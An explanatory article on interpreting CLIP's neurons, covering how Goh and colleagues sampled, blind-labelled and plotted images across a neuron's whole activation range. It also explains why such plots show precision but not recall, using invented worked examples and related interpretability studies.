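# Labelling the full activation range of CLIP neurons: what it adds to top-activating images

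## What is a CLIP neuron, and what do its top-activating images show?

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that single units inside CLIP, called neurons, respond to fairly abstract things, such as a particular politician, a region of the world or a state of mind. They reached most of these conclusions by looking at what activates a neuron most. For a few neurons, they also sampled images from the whole range of responses, from strong inhibition to strong firing. They sorted these images by hand without seeing the responses, then plotted how common each kind of image was at each level. How useful this extra work is depends on how much the top-activating images leave out.

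### How CLIP learns

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two networks trained together. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. They were trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text.

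At every training step the two networks process a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. Any picture in the batch could in principle go with any caption, which makes N² possible pairings, of which only N are real. For a picture vector u and a caption vector v, the measure of fit is the cosine similarity,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and training pushes it up for the N real pairs and down for the N² − N wrong ones. In effect each picture comes with a multiple-choice question that has 32,768 answers, and so does each caption. This is contrastive training. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make the network predict the exact words of a caption, and found that asking only which caption belongs to which picture was far more efficient.

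The training data affects what the neurons respond to. To collect the image-text pairs, Radford and colleagues searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries. The list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and also included the titles of its more popular articles, so names of people, places and television series were bound to turn up. Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP probably has neurons for public figures because it is hard to match a photograph of someone at a podium with its caption without distinguishing one politician from another.

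### A neuron and its activation

Goh and colleagues found abstract neurons like these in every version of CLIP they examined, but concentrated on a middle-sized one, RN50-x4. Its image encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that Radford and colleagues scaled up to about four times the original computation by making it wider and deeper and giving it larger images (288 pixels a side). The encoder's last convolutional layer has 2,560 channels.

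A channel is a learned filter that the network applies at every position of a coarse grid laid over the picture, so its raw output is a small map of numbers. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use the word only for one channel at one position. Here, a neuron is a channel, and its activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to the picture.

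The full-range plots depend on one more step, the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Feucht and Bau give a toy layer with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get 0.666. Another neuron has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, which give a sum of −3.018. After the ReLU, the first neuron outputs 0.666 and the second outputs 0. The second neuron would also output 0 if its sum were −0.01, so later layers would receive the same value in both cases.

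In CLIP, the ReLU comes at the end of each block of layers, after the network adds the block's input back to its output, as shown in *Source code for pyiqa.archs.clip_model*, from the public library IQA-PyTorch. After the last block, attention pooling takes a weighted sum over the grid positions, reducing the map to a single vector for comparison with the caption. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, measure a neuron's value after the final ReLU, which suits their aim of tracing what each neuron contributes to the output. Goh and colleagues plot the value before the ReLU, so their activations can be negative, and their plots can distinguish an image that strongly inhibits a neuron from one that merely fails to excite it.

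The raw scale of these activations is arbitrary and differs from neuron to neuron, so the plots divide each activation by the neuron's standard deviation over the dataset: z = a/σ. This gives the number of standard deviations from zero, not from the neuron's average. Activations have much thicker tails than a bell curve, under which the values above 30 that do occur would be practically impossible.

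### How researchers name a neuron

The most common method is to run a large collection of pictures through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look at the top ones. These are the neuron's top-activating images, also known as dataset examples. OpenAI published them for every neuron of RN50-x4 in an online catalogue named Microscope. A later public collection, the *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, holds up to 100 ImageNet pictures for each of the model's 2,560 neurons. ImageNet's training set alone has 1.28 million pictures, so someone who looks at all 100 for a neuron has seen fewer than one in ten thousand of ImageNet's pictures.

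Feature visualisation dispenses with the collection and makes a picture to order. In the form that Feucht and Bau trace to work by Dumitru Erhan in 2009, one looks for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the neuron's activation for image x and ρ fixes the image's overall magnitude. In practice one starts from noise and changes the pixels a little at a time in whichever direction raises h. Left to itself this often ends in patterns that no one can interpret, as the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) notes, so later versions add constraints that favour natural-looking results. Goh and colleagues added a further device for neurons that respond to several kinds of picture. They gathered examples of a theme such as faces, logos or written text, trained a simple classifier to pick out that theme from the network's lower layers, and used the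 classifier to steer the optimisation towards it. The same neuron then yields a face picture, a text picture and so on.

CLIP can read text in images to some extent, so one can also study a neuron by rendering English words as pictures, feeding them to the image side and listing the words that activate the neuron most. This method would make little sense for most earlier image models. Goh and colleagues used such lists to roughly count the neurons related to geography. In 64 of the 2,560 neurons, or 2.5%, all five of the strongest words were names of places, peoples or currencies.

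They used these tools to examine 50 neurons from the last layer, apparently chosen at random, and sorted them into three groups. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable. Another 9 (18%) were polysemantic, meaning that each neuron responded to several seemingly unrelated things that made sense individually. They could not yet interpret the remaining 3 (6%).

The 95% interval they give for the first figure, 64% to 88%, is what the textbook formula yields:

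0.76 ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.76 ± 0.12.

It allows for the luck of drawing these 50 neurons and not another 50. It makes no allowance for a different judge, who might have found a theme in 30 of them or in 45. And the verdict "interpretable" came from a preliminary look at feature visualisations, top-activating images and top words, all of which sit at the extreme end of a neuron's response. The 76% is best taken as the share of neurons whose strongest stimuli suggest a theme to a person. (For the neurons that appear by name in the article's overview, Goh and colleagues did look at hundreds of stimuli each before settling on a label, so those names rest on rather more than a top ten.)

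The polysemantic neurons are odder in CLIP than in earlier networks. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, seemingly because the words share a string of letters. A neuron with a clear label may also respond to more than one thing. When Bu and Gandelsman replaced each neuron's contribution to the output of the larger RN50x16 with a single direction in the space that images and captions share, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. With four directions per neuron, it recovered only to 70.0%. In one of their examples, a neuron's top-activating images show butterflies, but one of its routes to the output is most active for clothing with butterflies on it.

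Some of what CLIP represents has no dedicated neuron. OpenAI's staff noticed that the model could often recognise San Francisco in their personal photographs, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron.

### Two neurons with the same top ten

Suppose two neurons, A and B, have been through a million pictures, and that the same ten pictures come out on top for both. All ten show lighthouses. An invented table of what lies further down might look like this:

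| Standard deviations from zero | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | Lighthouses | Lighthouses |
| 3 to 20 | Lighthouses, smaller or further off | Chimneys, church spires, pylons, a few lighthouses |
| −3 to 3 | Everything else | Most other outdoor scenes |
| Below −3 | Nothing | Kitchens and living rooms |

Anyone working from the top ten images would call both A and B lighthouse neurons. The name is right for A, but B is closer to a detector of tall thin things against the sky, which activates most on lighthouses and less on interiors. The mistake matters more than it appears from the table, because strong activations are rare. If 50 pictures in the million activate B above 20 and 30,000 activate it between 3 and 20, then nearly every picture that noticeably activates B shows a chimney or a spire.

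This difference is usually called selectivity, the degree to which a neuron responds to one category and not to others. The term is ambiguous without a measure. Neuron A is perfectly selective above 3 standard deviations, in the sense that every image in that range shows a lighthouse, while neuron B is perfectly selective only above 20.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved a general version of this. Give someone the image that excites a unit most, the image that excites it least, and the unit's value for each. Let them use any rule they like to predict its response to all other images. Then there is always some unit f with exactly those extremes for which the rule D goes badly wrong somewhere:

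max |f(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2.

Answering "halfway" for every image does no worse than that, so in the worst case the person learns nothing about the other images from the two extreme ones. The theorem covers neural networks in general, but it doesn't hold for some very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable, which two points fully determine. Adding the most inhibiting image to the most exciting one therefore doesn't solve the problem. Ten top-activating images would hardly help more, since they still don't determine which images produce intermediate activations.

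But the proof shows only that such a twin exists among all possible units, not that training produces one, so real neurons may not have this problem. The 2019 survey had already warned, however, that the usual nine top images may reflect only one of several kinds of feature that a unit responds strongly to.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed crowd workers nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine from the opposite extreme, then asked which of two new images excites it more. When the new images were also the most extreme in the dataset, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This held across nine networks, including a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Feature visualisations helped less than natural images for every network. The researchers then made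 the task slightly harder for two of the networks, including the CLIP ResNet-50, by drawing the new images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations they fell nearly to chance. Images at the 99th percentile still excite the unit more than 99% of others do, so they are far from the middle of the range. The units came from layers throughout each network, so the result may not apply directly to the last layer of RN50-x4, where Goh and colleagues found such clear themes. But it suggests that we should expect to find neurons like neuron B.

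Goh and colleagues had reached the same conclusion two years earlier, that to understand a neuron, one should also look at the images that barely excite it and those that inhibit it. They did so for three neurons: one that responds to Donald Trump, one that responds to content about mental illness, and one of the model's several Africa neurons. Nick Cammarata made all three plots and labelled more than 1,500 images for them. The Spider-Man neuron, the best-known one, has no such plot. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered it through top-activating images.

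## How are the images sampled, labelled and plotted?

Cammarata had already used the method on a much simpler neuron. *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, is about a small family of neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each neuron responds to curved lines at a particular angle. Feature visualisation produced a curve every time, but it did not show what the neurons respond to at ordinary levels of activation. Many of the top-activating images for one neuron, 3b:379, were clocks, so someone who saw only those images might have called it a clock detector.

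### Labelling a curve neuron

3b:379 sits early in the network, so each of its activations depends on only a small crop of a picture. Its average activation before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires (has an activation above zero) in just 11% of cases. Cammarata cut the activation scale into bins 100 units wide, randomly drew a fixed number of images from each, and sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. There were four groups:

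- **Curve:** a curve at roughly the neuron's preferred angle, crossing most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with at least one clear defect, such as being too flat, slightly off-angle or interrupted by a corner.
- **Unrelated:** no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

When Cammarata matched the labels back to the activations and plotted each label's share at each activation level, the labels separated cleanly, with curves dominating where the neuron fired strongly. In a separate display of random images arranged by activation, weak positive activations came from flawed curves, and activations near zero came mostly from straight lines or images with no arc. The strongest negative activations came from curves facing the wrong way. 3b:379 therefore resembles neuron A in the lighthouse example, in that the images that excite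 it weakly are mostly poorer versions of those that excite it strongly.

Many images that excited the neuron, however, had ended up outside both curve groups. To find out why, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each of the previous layer's outputs by its weight to find its contribution to the activation, then used feature visualisation to turn those contributions into a picture. Many of these images contained faint curves. Cammarata had missed them partly because hours of looking at curves produce afterimages, which made it hard to tell a faint curve from an illusion.

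### The procedure for CLIP

Goh and colleagues had the labeller look through the sampled images first, then create categories based on what they saw. One can define a curve before looking at any data, but it is much harder to list in advance the kinds of picture that might matter to a neuron for Donald Trump.

The CLIP plots also needed a different treatment of inhibition. For 3b:379, a single category covers it, because the geometric opposite of a curve is a curve turned the other way. A politician has no such obvious opposite, so the CLIP plots extend down to the most strongly inhibiting images, with categories for whatever appears there. The article's author contributions credit Cammarata with discovering that negative activations before the ReLU are often interpretable, which top-activating images could not have shown.

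Cammarata labelled about 650 images for the Trump neuron and more than 400 for the Africa neuron. If the total, given as "more than 1,500", is only slightly above that number, roughly 450 were for the mental-illness neuron.

The steps below follow the appendix to the CLIP article. The appendix doesn't mention shuffling the images, but steps 4 and 5 would make little sense without it.

1. Take a large validation set, meaning images that the model did not train on, from the same source as the training data.
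2. Run every image through the model and record the neuron's activation a before the ReLU. Note the lowest value, a_min, the highest, a_max, and the standard deviation, σ.
3. Divide the span from a_min to a_max into K bins of equal width, w = (a_max − a_min) / K.
4. Go through the images in random order and put each into the bin for its activation. Once a bin holds m images, ignore any more that belong there. The middle bins fill almost at once. To fill the outermost ones, Goh and colleagues had to check millions of images.
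5. Mix up the K × m images and hide their activations.
6. Look through them and choose categories, with the current hypothesis about the neuron in mind.
7. Assign each image to a category, still without seeing its activation.
8. Restore the activations. For each category c and bin k, calculate the share n(c, k) / m, where n(c, k) is the number of images in the bin with that label. Plot the shares against a/σ, the number of standard deviations from zero.

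The result is an estimate of the probability that an image belongs to each category, given how strongly it activates the neuron.

### Why use a validation set from the training distribution?

That probability depends on the image collection as well as on the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to red caps and red flags. In a collection with nine caps for every flag, caps will make up 90% of the bin they share, and if we swap the proportions, they will make up 10%. A validation set from the training distribution has the mix of images the neuron was trained on, while ImageNet has a mix chosen for another purpose.

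Outsiders can't fully reproduce this procedure because OpenAI did not release the 400 million training pairs. It did release the weights of RN50-x4 with the article, so anyone can record the activations. Repeating the procedure on another large web collection would test whether the same categories appear at the same activation levels, though it probably wouldn't reproduce the exact shares.

### Why equal-width bins, with the same number of images in each?

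Strong activations are so rare that most ways of sampling miss them. Take an invented neuron whose activations run from −15 to 35 standard deviations. Of every million images, 8,000 activate it above 5, 125 above 20 and 8 above 30. A labeller has time for 650 images and could draw them in several ways:

| How the 650 images are drawn | Expected number above 20 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| At random from the whole collection | 0.08 |
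| 65 from each tenth of the collection, ranked by activation | 0.08 |
| 65 from each of ten equal-width bins | 195 |

Percentile bins (the second row) capture high activations no better than random sampling does, because each bin holds the same number of images, however wide its range of activations. The top tenth contains 100,000 images per million, and only 125 of them are above 20. With either method, a labeller would have to repeat the whole exercise about twelve times to expect a single image above 20.

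Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried both kinds of spacing in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, where they generated pictures for 32 points along various directions in InceptionV1's activation space. When they placed the points so that an equal share of the observed activations lay between neighbours, too many fell near zero. Spacing the points at equal distances gave the most informative pictures, though they judged this by eye because they had no measure of interpretability.

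The drawback of this procedure is the computing time it takes. In the invented example, finding 65 images between 30 and 35 means checking about eight million. But computing time is easier to supply than a person's attention, and nobody has to look at the millions of images the procedure rejects.

Equal-width bins also depend on the two most extreme images in the collection. A single image at 70 standard deviations would double the top of the scale, widen every bin and leave several nearly empty. Because images become rarer so quickly as activation gets stronger, those within a bin cluster towards its weaker end. For example, if the number of images above a given level falls by three quarters every 5 standard deviations, half of those between 20 and 25 will lie below about 21.7.

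Using a fixed number per bin is a separate choice. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, took the CLIP plots as the model for an automatic version. They divide a neuron's range into eight equal-width bins, from zero to its maximum, and plot the share of images in each bin that belong to each ImageNet class or broader group of classes. Since the labels already exist, they can use every image and have no need to cap the bins. The strongest bins then contain far fewer images than the weakest, so their shares are much noisier. Someone labelling by hand can't afford the full contents of the middle bins anyway, and a cap spreads the effort evenly. For a true share p, the 95% margin of error is about

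±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / m),

which for a given p is the same in every bin if m is the same.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a reasonable objection to this kind of sampling, in response to later work on language models. Anthropic showed text examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation for the components it found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. A reader who sees equal numbers of examples from each interval can easily forget that nearly all activations fall in the lowest ones. The critique recommends using intervals that each hold a tenth of the activations, or at least labelling each interval with its share of all activations, such as 0.4%. Labelling seems better, because it keeps the strong examples visible while showing how rare they are. The CLIP plots have no such labels, and the next section discusses how this affects reading them.

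### Why hide the activations?

Many pictures are borderline. A crowd at a rally, with a few red hats in the distance, could be labelled as related to Trump or simply as a crowd. A labeller who knew that the picture activates the neuron at 25 standard deviations would be tempted to choose the Trump label, or the crowd label if the activation were 1 standard deviation. A few dozen such decisions, even honest ones, would make the categories separate more neatly than they really do. Hiding the activations from the labeller prevents these errors from depending directly on them.

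Blinding doesn't hide the hypothesis from the labeller, who knows which neuron is under study and chose the categories with an idea of what it does. Dey and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in their own, unblinded work, since people notice changes in an attribute more readily if they already expect it to matter. The labeller can also guess where some images fall on the plot. If the plot is for a Trump neuron, for example, a portrait of Trump is likely to have come from the right-hand end.

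The appendix describes blinding as part of the general procedure, so the most natural reading is that all three plots were labelled blind. But it isn't quite clear how strict the blinding was for the Trump neuron. The captions for the other two plots state that the labeller couldn't see the activations, and the Trump caption doesn't. Elsewhere, Goh and colleagues recall being surprised "as we were labeling" by which images had strongly negative activations, which a blinded labeller could only have found out afterwards. They may mean the whole exercise, including the final step of putting the activations back.

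### Why measure before the ReLU?

For 3b:379, plotting values after the ReLU would put 89% of cases at zero, including both straight lines and opposing curves. Only the values before the ReLU show the difference between them.

Later versions of the method have often left out negative activations. Oikarinen and Weng start their bins at zero, as do Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of a small language model. The 2023 team compared the model's neurons with "features", which are combinations of neurons that a second network had learned to pick out and are never negative by construction. They divided each range into 11 equal intervals and had a blinded annotator score 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The annotator judged how well each interval fitted an overall hypothesis about the feature or neuron, rather than sorting examples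 into categories. Olah and Shan Carter worked on both this study and the CLIP article, and the 2023 team regarded the emphasis on top examples as a weakness of their earlier research. They found that many neurons that seem to respond to one thing also respond to others further down the range.

### What the appendix leaves out

The CLIP appendix gives neither the number of bins, K, nor the number of images in each, m. Their product is about 650, which could mean 20 bins of 32 or 33 images, or 60 bins of about 11. If half the images at some activation level belong to a category, the margin of error is ±17 percentage points in the first case and ±30 in the second. A narrow bump in a plot might therefore be a real change or chance variation among a few images.

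OpenAI published a code repository for the article, named clip-featurevis. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, it reproduces "some of the diagrams" and takes up 7.81 KB. The repository is too small to contain the labelled images, and its name suggests that it covers feature visualisation rather than these plots.

A more serious omission is the rule for reducing a neuron's activations on an image to one number. No such rule was necessary for the curve neuron, because each activation belonged to one small crop. In the last layer of CLIP, a neuron has an activation at every position on a grid. In a copy of the CLIP code on Hugging Face, each side of the grid is the image size divided by 32. For RN50-x4 this is 288 / 32 = 9, so each image gives 81 activations.

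Oikarinen and Weng call the rule for combining the activations at different positions a summary function, which can be the mean or the maximum. The choice can reverse the order of two images. Suppose that a photograph with a small flag in one corner produces 60 at one position and 0 at the other 80, while a street scene produces 5 everywhere. The flag photograph ranks higher by the maximum (60 against 5) but lower by the mean (0.74 against 5). The top of the range will therefore contain more images with small, distinctive objects if the plot uses the maximum, and more images that activate the neuron across the whole picture if it uses the mean.

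The rule also affects what a negative activation means. Suppose an image produces 40 at one position and −1 at each of the other 80. Its mean is (40 − 80) / 81, or about −0.5, so it would appear among the inhibited images, even though the ReLU acts on each position separately and would pass the 40 to the rest of the model. If Goh and colleagues used the maximum, a negative value means that the neuron was inactive at every position, but if they used the mean, a value slightly below zero could still come from an image that activated the neuron somewhere.

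Oikarinen and Weng have good reason to use the mean for their main target, an ordinary ResNet-50, because that network averages over positions straight after its last convolutional layer and passes on the result. CLIP instead uses attention pooling, whose weights vary from image to image, so neither the mean nor the maximum matches it in general. Anyone repeating the CLIP plots would do well to try both and see whether the categories move.

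## How should a conditional-probability plot be read?

For category c and bin k, the height of a line on one of these plots estimates

P(c | k) = the probability that an image belongs to c, given that its activation falls in bin k.

Each line shows P(c | k), the share of images in an activation bin that belong to the category. This is easily confused with P(k | c), the share of the category's images that fall in the bin. If a line reaches 92% at the right-hand end, 92% of the images in the highest activation bin belong to the category, but hardly any of the category's images may activate the neuron that strongly.

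P(c | k) is the neuron's precision at activation level k, which is the share of images at that level that belong to category c. P(k | c) is its recall, which is the share of all images in category c that activate the neuron to that level. The CLIP plots show only precision.

Medical tests involve the same distinction. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test that is positive for 90% of people with a condition and negative for 80% of people without it. If half the people tested have the condition, 82% of the positive results are correct. If only 5% have it, 19% are correct, even though the test detects the condition equally well. Likewise, a rare category can have a low line on the plot even if the neuron responds to it readily.

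A category's share of a bin means little without the base rate, which is the category's share of the whole collection. If half of all images show people, a line for "people" at 50% in the strongest bin doesn't indicate that the neuron responds more strongly to people. The bins near zero are a fair guide to the base rate of a common category, because most images fall there, but not of a rare one, because a few dozen labelled images may not include a single example.

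### A worked example

Bayes' rule converts precision into recall, but it needs one more quantity, N_k, the number of images in the whole collection that fall in bin k:

P(k | c) = P(c | k) N_k / Σ_j P(c | j) N_j.

The sum runs over all the bins, so the denominator is the total number of images in the category. Suppose that a neuron has been through a million images, with the following invented results:

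| Bin | Images, N_k | In the category | Precision, P(c \| k) | Recall, P(k \| c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 46 | 92% | 1.9% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 16.4% |
| Weak | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 81.8% |
| Zero or below | 898,950 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A conditional-probability plot of this neuron would show a line climbing from 2% to 40% to 92%. Over the same range, the number of images in the category falls from 2,000 to 400 to 46. The line rises only because the number of other images falls faster. A typical image in this category activates the neuron weakly, and only 46 of the 2,446 fall in the strong bin.

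Lowering the threshold for what counts as a response finds more of the category but also lets in more of everything else:

| Bins that count as a response | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 92% | 1.9% |
| Middle and strong | 42.5% | 18.2% |
| Weak, middle and strong | 2.4% | 100% |

The middle row comes from 446 category images among 1,050, or about 42%. Someone who labelled 50 images from each bin and simply added up the labels would get about 20 category images from the middle bin and 46 from the strong one, or 66 out of 100. That is far too high, because the middle bin has 20 times as many images as the strong one and should count for 20 times as much. Any figure that covers several bins with the same number of labels in each, such as one for "everything above 15 standard deviations", needs each bin to be weighted by its number of images.

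Goh and colleagues warn in their appendix that the plots don't show recall, because images of a rare category that fail to activate the neuron are far outnumbered by other images with activations near zero. They could easily have published the number of images in each bin, which requires only a record of the activations and no labelling. With these counts, a reader could at least attempt the calculation above.

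### Why the thick tails matter

The bins differ so much in size because the number of images falls roughly exponentially as activation rises. If the number above activation a is proportional to e^(−a/s) for some constant s, each increase of s in activation divides that number by about 2.7. If activations followed a bell curve, each further increase of s would divide it by more than the last.

The distribution of a neuron's activations is only roughly exponential. If it were exactly exponential with the same standard deviation, only about one image in ten trillion would exceed 30 standard deviations. Goh and colleagues found examples above that level in CLIP's neurons, so the tails must thin out more slowly than a single exponential fitted to all the activations.

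Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, found something similar in three older image networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. After the first layer, bell curves fitted the activations very poorly, exponential curves fitted much better, and two more flexible families of curves fitted better still. The tails grew longer with depth, and in the deeper layers they could be longer than exponential. They shortened again in the last layer for two simple image sets, but not for two harder ones. Chapman and Farvardin did not test CLIP, though RN50-x4 uses an enlarged version of ResNet-50.

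Because of these tails, a category's share of a bin can be too small to see on the plot and still greatly affect recall. In the invented example, if 0.046% of the weak bin's images belonged to the category, that bin would hold as many category images as the strong bin. That share would be about a quarter of a pixel high on a plot 500 pixels tall.

### Why recall depends on the weakest images

If the true rate in the weak bin were 1% instead of 2%, the category would have 1,446 images, and the combined recall of the middle and strong bins would rise from 18.2% to 30.8%. A labeller could cause this error by wrongly putting one in every hundred unrelated images into the category. The same mistake rate in the strong bin would make almost no difference, because only four of its images are unrelated.

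Chance alone can do worse. Say that the labeller sorts 50 images from the weak bin without any mistakes, and that the shares in the other two bins are exactly right. With a true rate of 2%, the possible outcomes are:

| Category images among the 50 | Chance of this outcome | Estimated recall, middle and strong bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 19% | 10.0% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 6.9% or less |

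If 2% of the images in the weak bin belong to the category, a labeller who checks 50 of them will find none more than a third of the time, and would conclude that every image in the category activates the neuron at least moderately. Finding none in 50 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 6%. Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point would require labelling about 3,000 images from the weak bin, more than four times the number that Cammarata labelled for the whole Trump plot.

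Lawyers have the same problem when they search large archives for documents relevant to a case. To estimate recall, they must sample both the documents the search returned and the much larger set it didn't return. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, estimates the number of relevant documents in each set by multiplying its size by the relevant share of its sample, as in the calculation above. In one of his examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant ones among the other 100,000. True recall is 25%, but with samples of 100 documents from each set, the estimates average 31%. Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to take a small sample of the documents it didn't return, since they are then less likely to find any relevant ones.

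Labelling the same number of images in each bin is a sensible way to draw the precision curve, but it estimates recall poorly. A good recall estimate would require most of the labelled images to come from the weak bin, where nearly every image is unrelated.

### High precision with low recall in a real network

This combination also occurs in a real network. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using about 720,000 ImageNet pictures that it had classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the 60 top-activating images were Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the full set, and 72 Monarchs gave an activation of exactly 0.

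When the threshold was set to best balance catching Monarchs against excluding everything else, more than 99% of the images above it showed something other than a Monarch. A stricter test ranks all the images by activation and counts how many of one class come before the first image of any other class. Another unit did best in the network on this test, but only 8% of the Monarchs came before the first image of another class.

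Gale and colleagues conclude that neither unit should be called a Monarch detector. That seems right if "detector" means something that separates Monarchs from other pictures on its own. But the first unit does respond to Monarchs: its activation averaged about 39 for them, on a scale that reached 95, and was 0 for more than 80% of all the pictures. Because fewer than one in 500 of the pictures are Monarchs, even a unit that strongly prefers them can produce many false positives. Such a unit could still be useful to later layers, which combine it with others.

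Low recall can also mean that other neurons respond to part of the concept. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP's Europe neuron responds to the names of European cities, but its general United States neuron mostly doesn't respond to the names of American cities. More specific neurons, such as one for the West Coast, respond to them instead. The United States neuron would therefore have low recall for images connected with the country, though the model as a whole might still recognise them well.

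Precision on its own also favours labels that are too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds only to pets. Among pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it responds to the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" has perfect precision, because everything that activates the neuron is an animal, but its recall is only 50%. "Dog" has perfect recall and a precision of 67%. Only "pet" scores 100% on both. (They use the two words the other way round, calling the share of activating images that fit the label "recall", so anyone comparing their results with the CLIP plots has to swap them.)

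They then tested 18 measures of how well a label describes a neuron. In one test they randomly removed half of the correct category labels, and in another they added wrong ones. A good measure should give a lower score in both tests. Only five measures did, including the F1-score, which combines precision and recall as 2PR / (P + R). In the invented example, the F1-score is 3.7% for the strong bin alone, 25.5% for the middle and strong bins together, and 4.7% for all three. By that measure, the neuron detects its category best at a threshold above which fewer than half of the images belong to the category.

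The lines in the CLIP plots depend on how broadly the labeller defines each category. A labeller who counts every political rally as related to Trump will get a higher line for the same neuron than one who counts only pictures of Trump. Since the labeller chooses the categories after looking at the images, a high line may partly reflect a broad definition.

One can measure recall without labelling thousands of weakly activating images by collecting images that belong to the category and recording how strongly each activates the neuron. Goh and colleagues did this in a second chart for the Trump neuron, using image searches for named people. They caution that such a sample may not be representative. Image searches tend to return clear, typical pictures, which probably activate the neuron more than the average picture in the category does.

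Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated this approach for language-model features of the kind that Bricken and colleagues studied. For each feature, they had a language model write new texts with the same properties as those that activated the feature, then checked whether the new texts also activated it. Many features that seemed easy to interpret often failed to activate on the new texts. People who compared the texts confirmed that the new ones resembled the originals, so poor imitations do not explain these failures. The evidence comes from language models, not CLIP, but it suggests that a clean set of activating examples does not guarantee high recall.

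### How much can one bin tell you?

Precision has its own sampling error. Suppose that a bin holds 10 labelled images and 9 belong to the category. The textbook formula gives 90% ± 19 percentage points, which runs up to an impossible 109%. The Wilson interval avoids this by pulling the estimate towards 50% and allowing the margins to be unequal:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

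where p is the observed share, n is the number of images and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 9 out of 10, it runs from about 60% to 98%. If all 10 images belong to the category, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. With 32 images in the bin, 29 of them in the category, it narrows to between 76% and 97%.

These intervals are so wide that a difference between two bins can easily be due to chance. If one bin has 9 out of 10 images in the category and its neighbour has 6, the line drops by 30 percentage points, but the neighbour's interval runs from 31% to 83% and overlaps the first bin's. With 20 bins, one would also expect about one of the 95% intervals for a given category to miss the true share. A rise over several neighbouring bins is more reliable evidence than a single peak or dip.

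The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which images happened to be sampled. They don't account for images the labeller put in the wrong category, or for how the results might differ in a new collection with a different mix of images.

### Weighting by contribution to expected value

Cammarata and colleagues encountered the recall problem in *Curve Detectors*. They combined their labels for the curve neuron 3b:379 with the distribution of its activations across ImageNet, so that each activation level took up space in proportion to its frequency. Strong activations became too rare to see. Most of the images labelled as curves also seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves, and decided not to publish a precision-recall curve because those errors could dominate it.

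They also questioned whether frequency was the right way to weigh activations. If a neuron outputs zero for most images, do those images matter for understanding what it does? And how much does it matter if the neuron frequently barely fires? Their alternative was to multiply each activation a by its probability density p(a). The product, a × p(a), is that activation's contribution to the neuron's expected value, or average output. For a category c, the share of the total is

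S(c) = Σ_k ā_k N_k P(c | k) / Σ_k ā_k N_k,

where ā_k is the mean activation in bin k and the sums cover only the bins above zero. This assumes that category images activate the neuron as strongly, on average, as the other images in their bin.

In the invented example, let the mean activations be 3, 15 and 35:

| Bin | Images × mean activation | Part from the category |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 300,000 | 6,000 |
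| Middle | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Strong | 1,750 | 1,610 |
| Total | 316,750 | 13,610 |

The category accounts for about 4.3% (13,610 / 316,750) of the neuron's total activation. That is more than its 2.4% share of the images that activate the neuron, but nearly 96% of the activation still comes from outside the category. In this respect, the neuron resembles neuron B in the lighthouse example.

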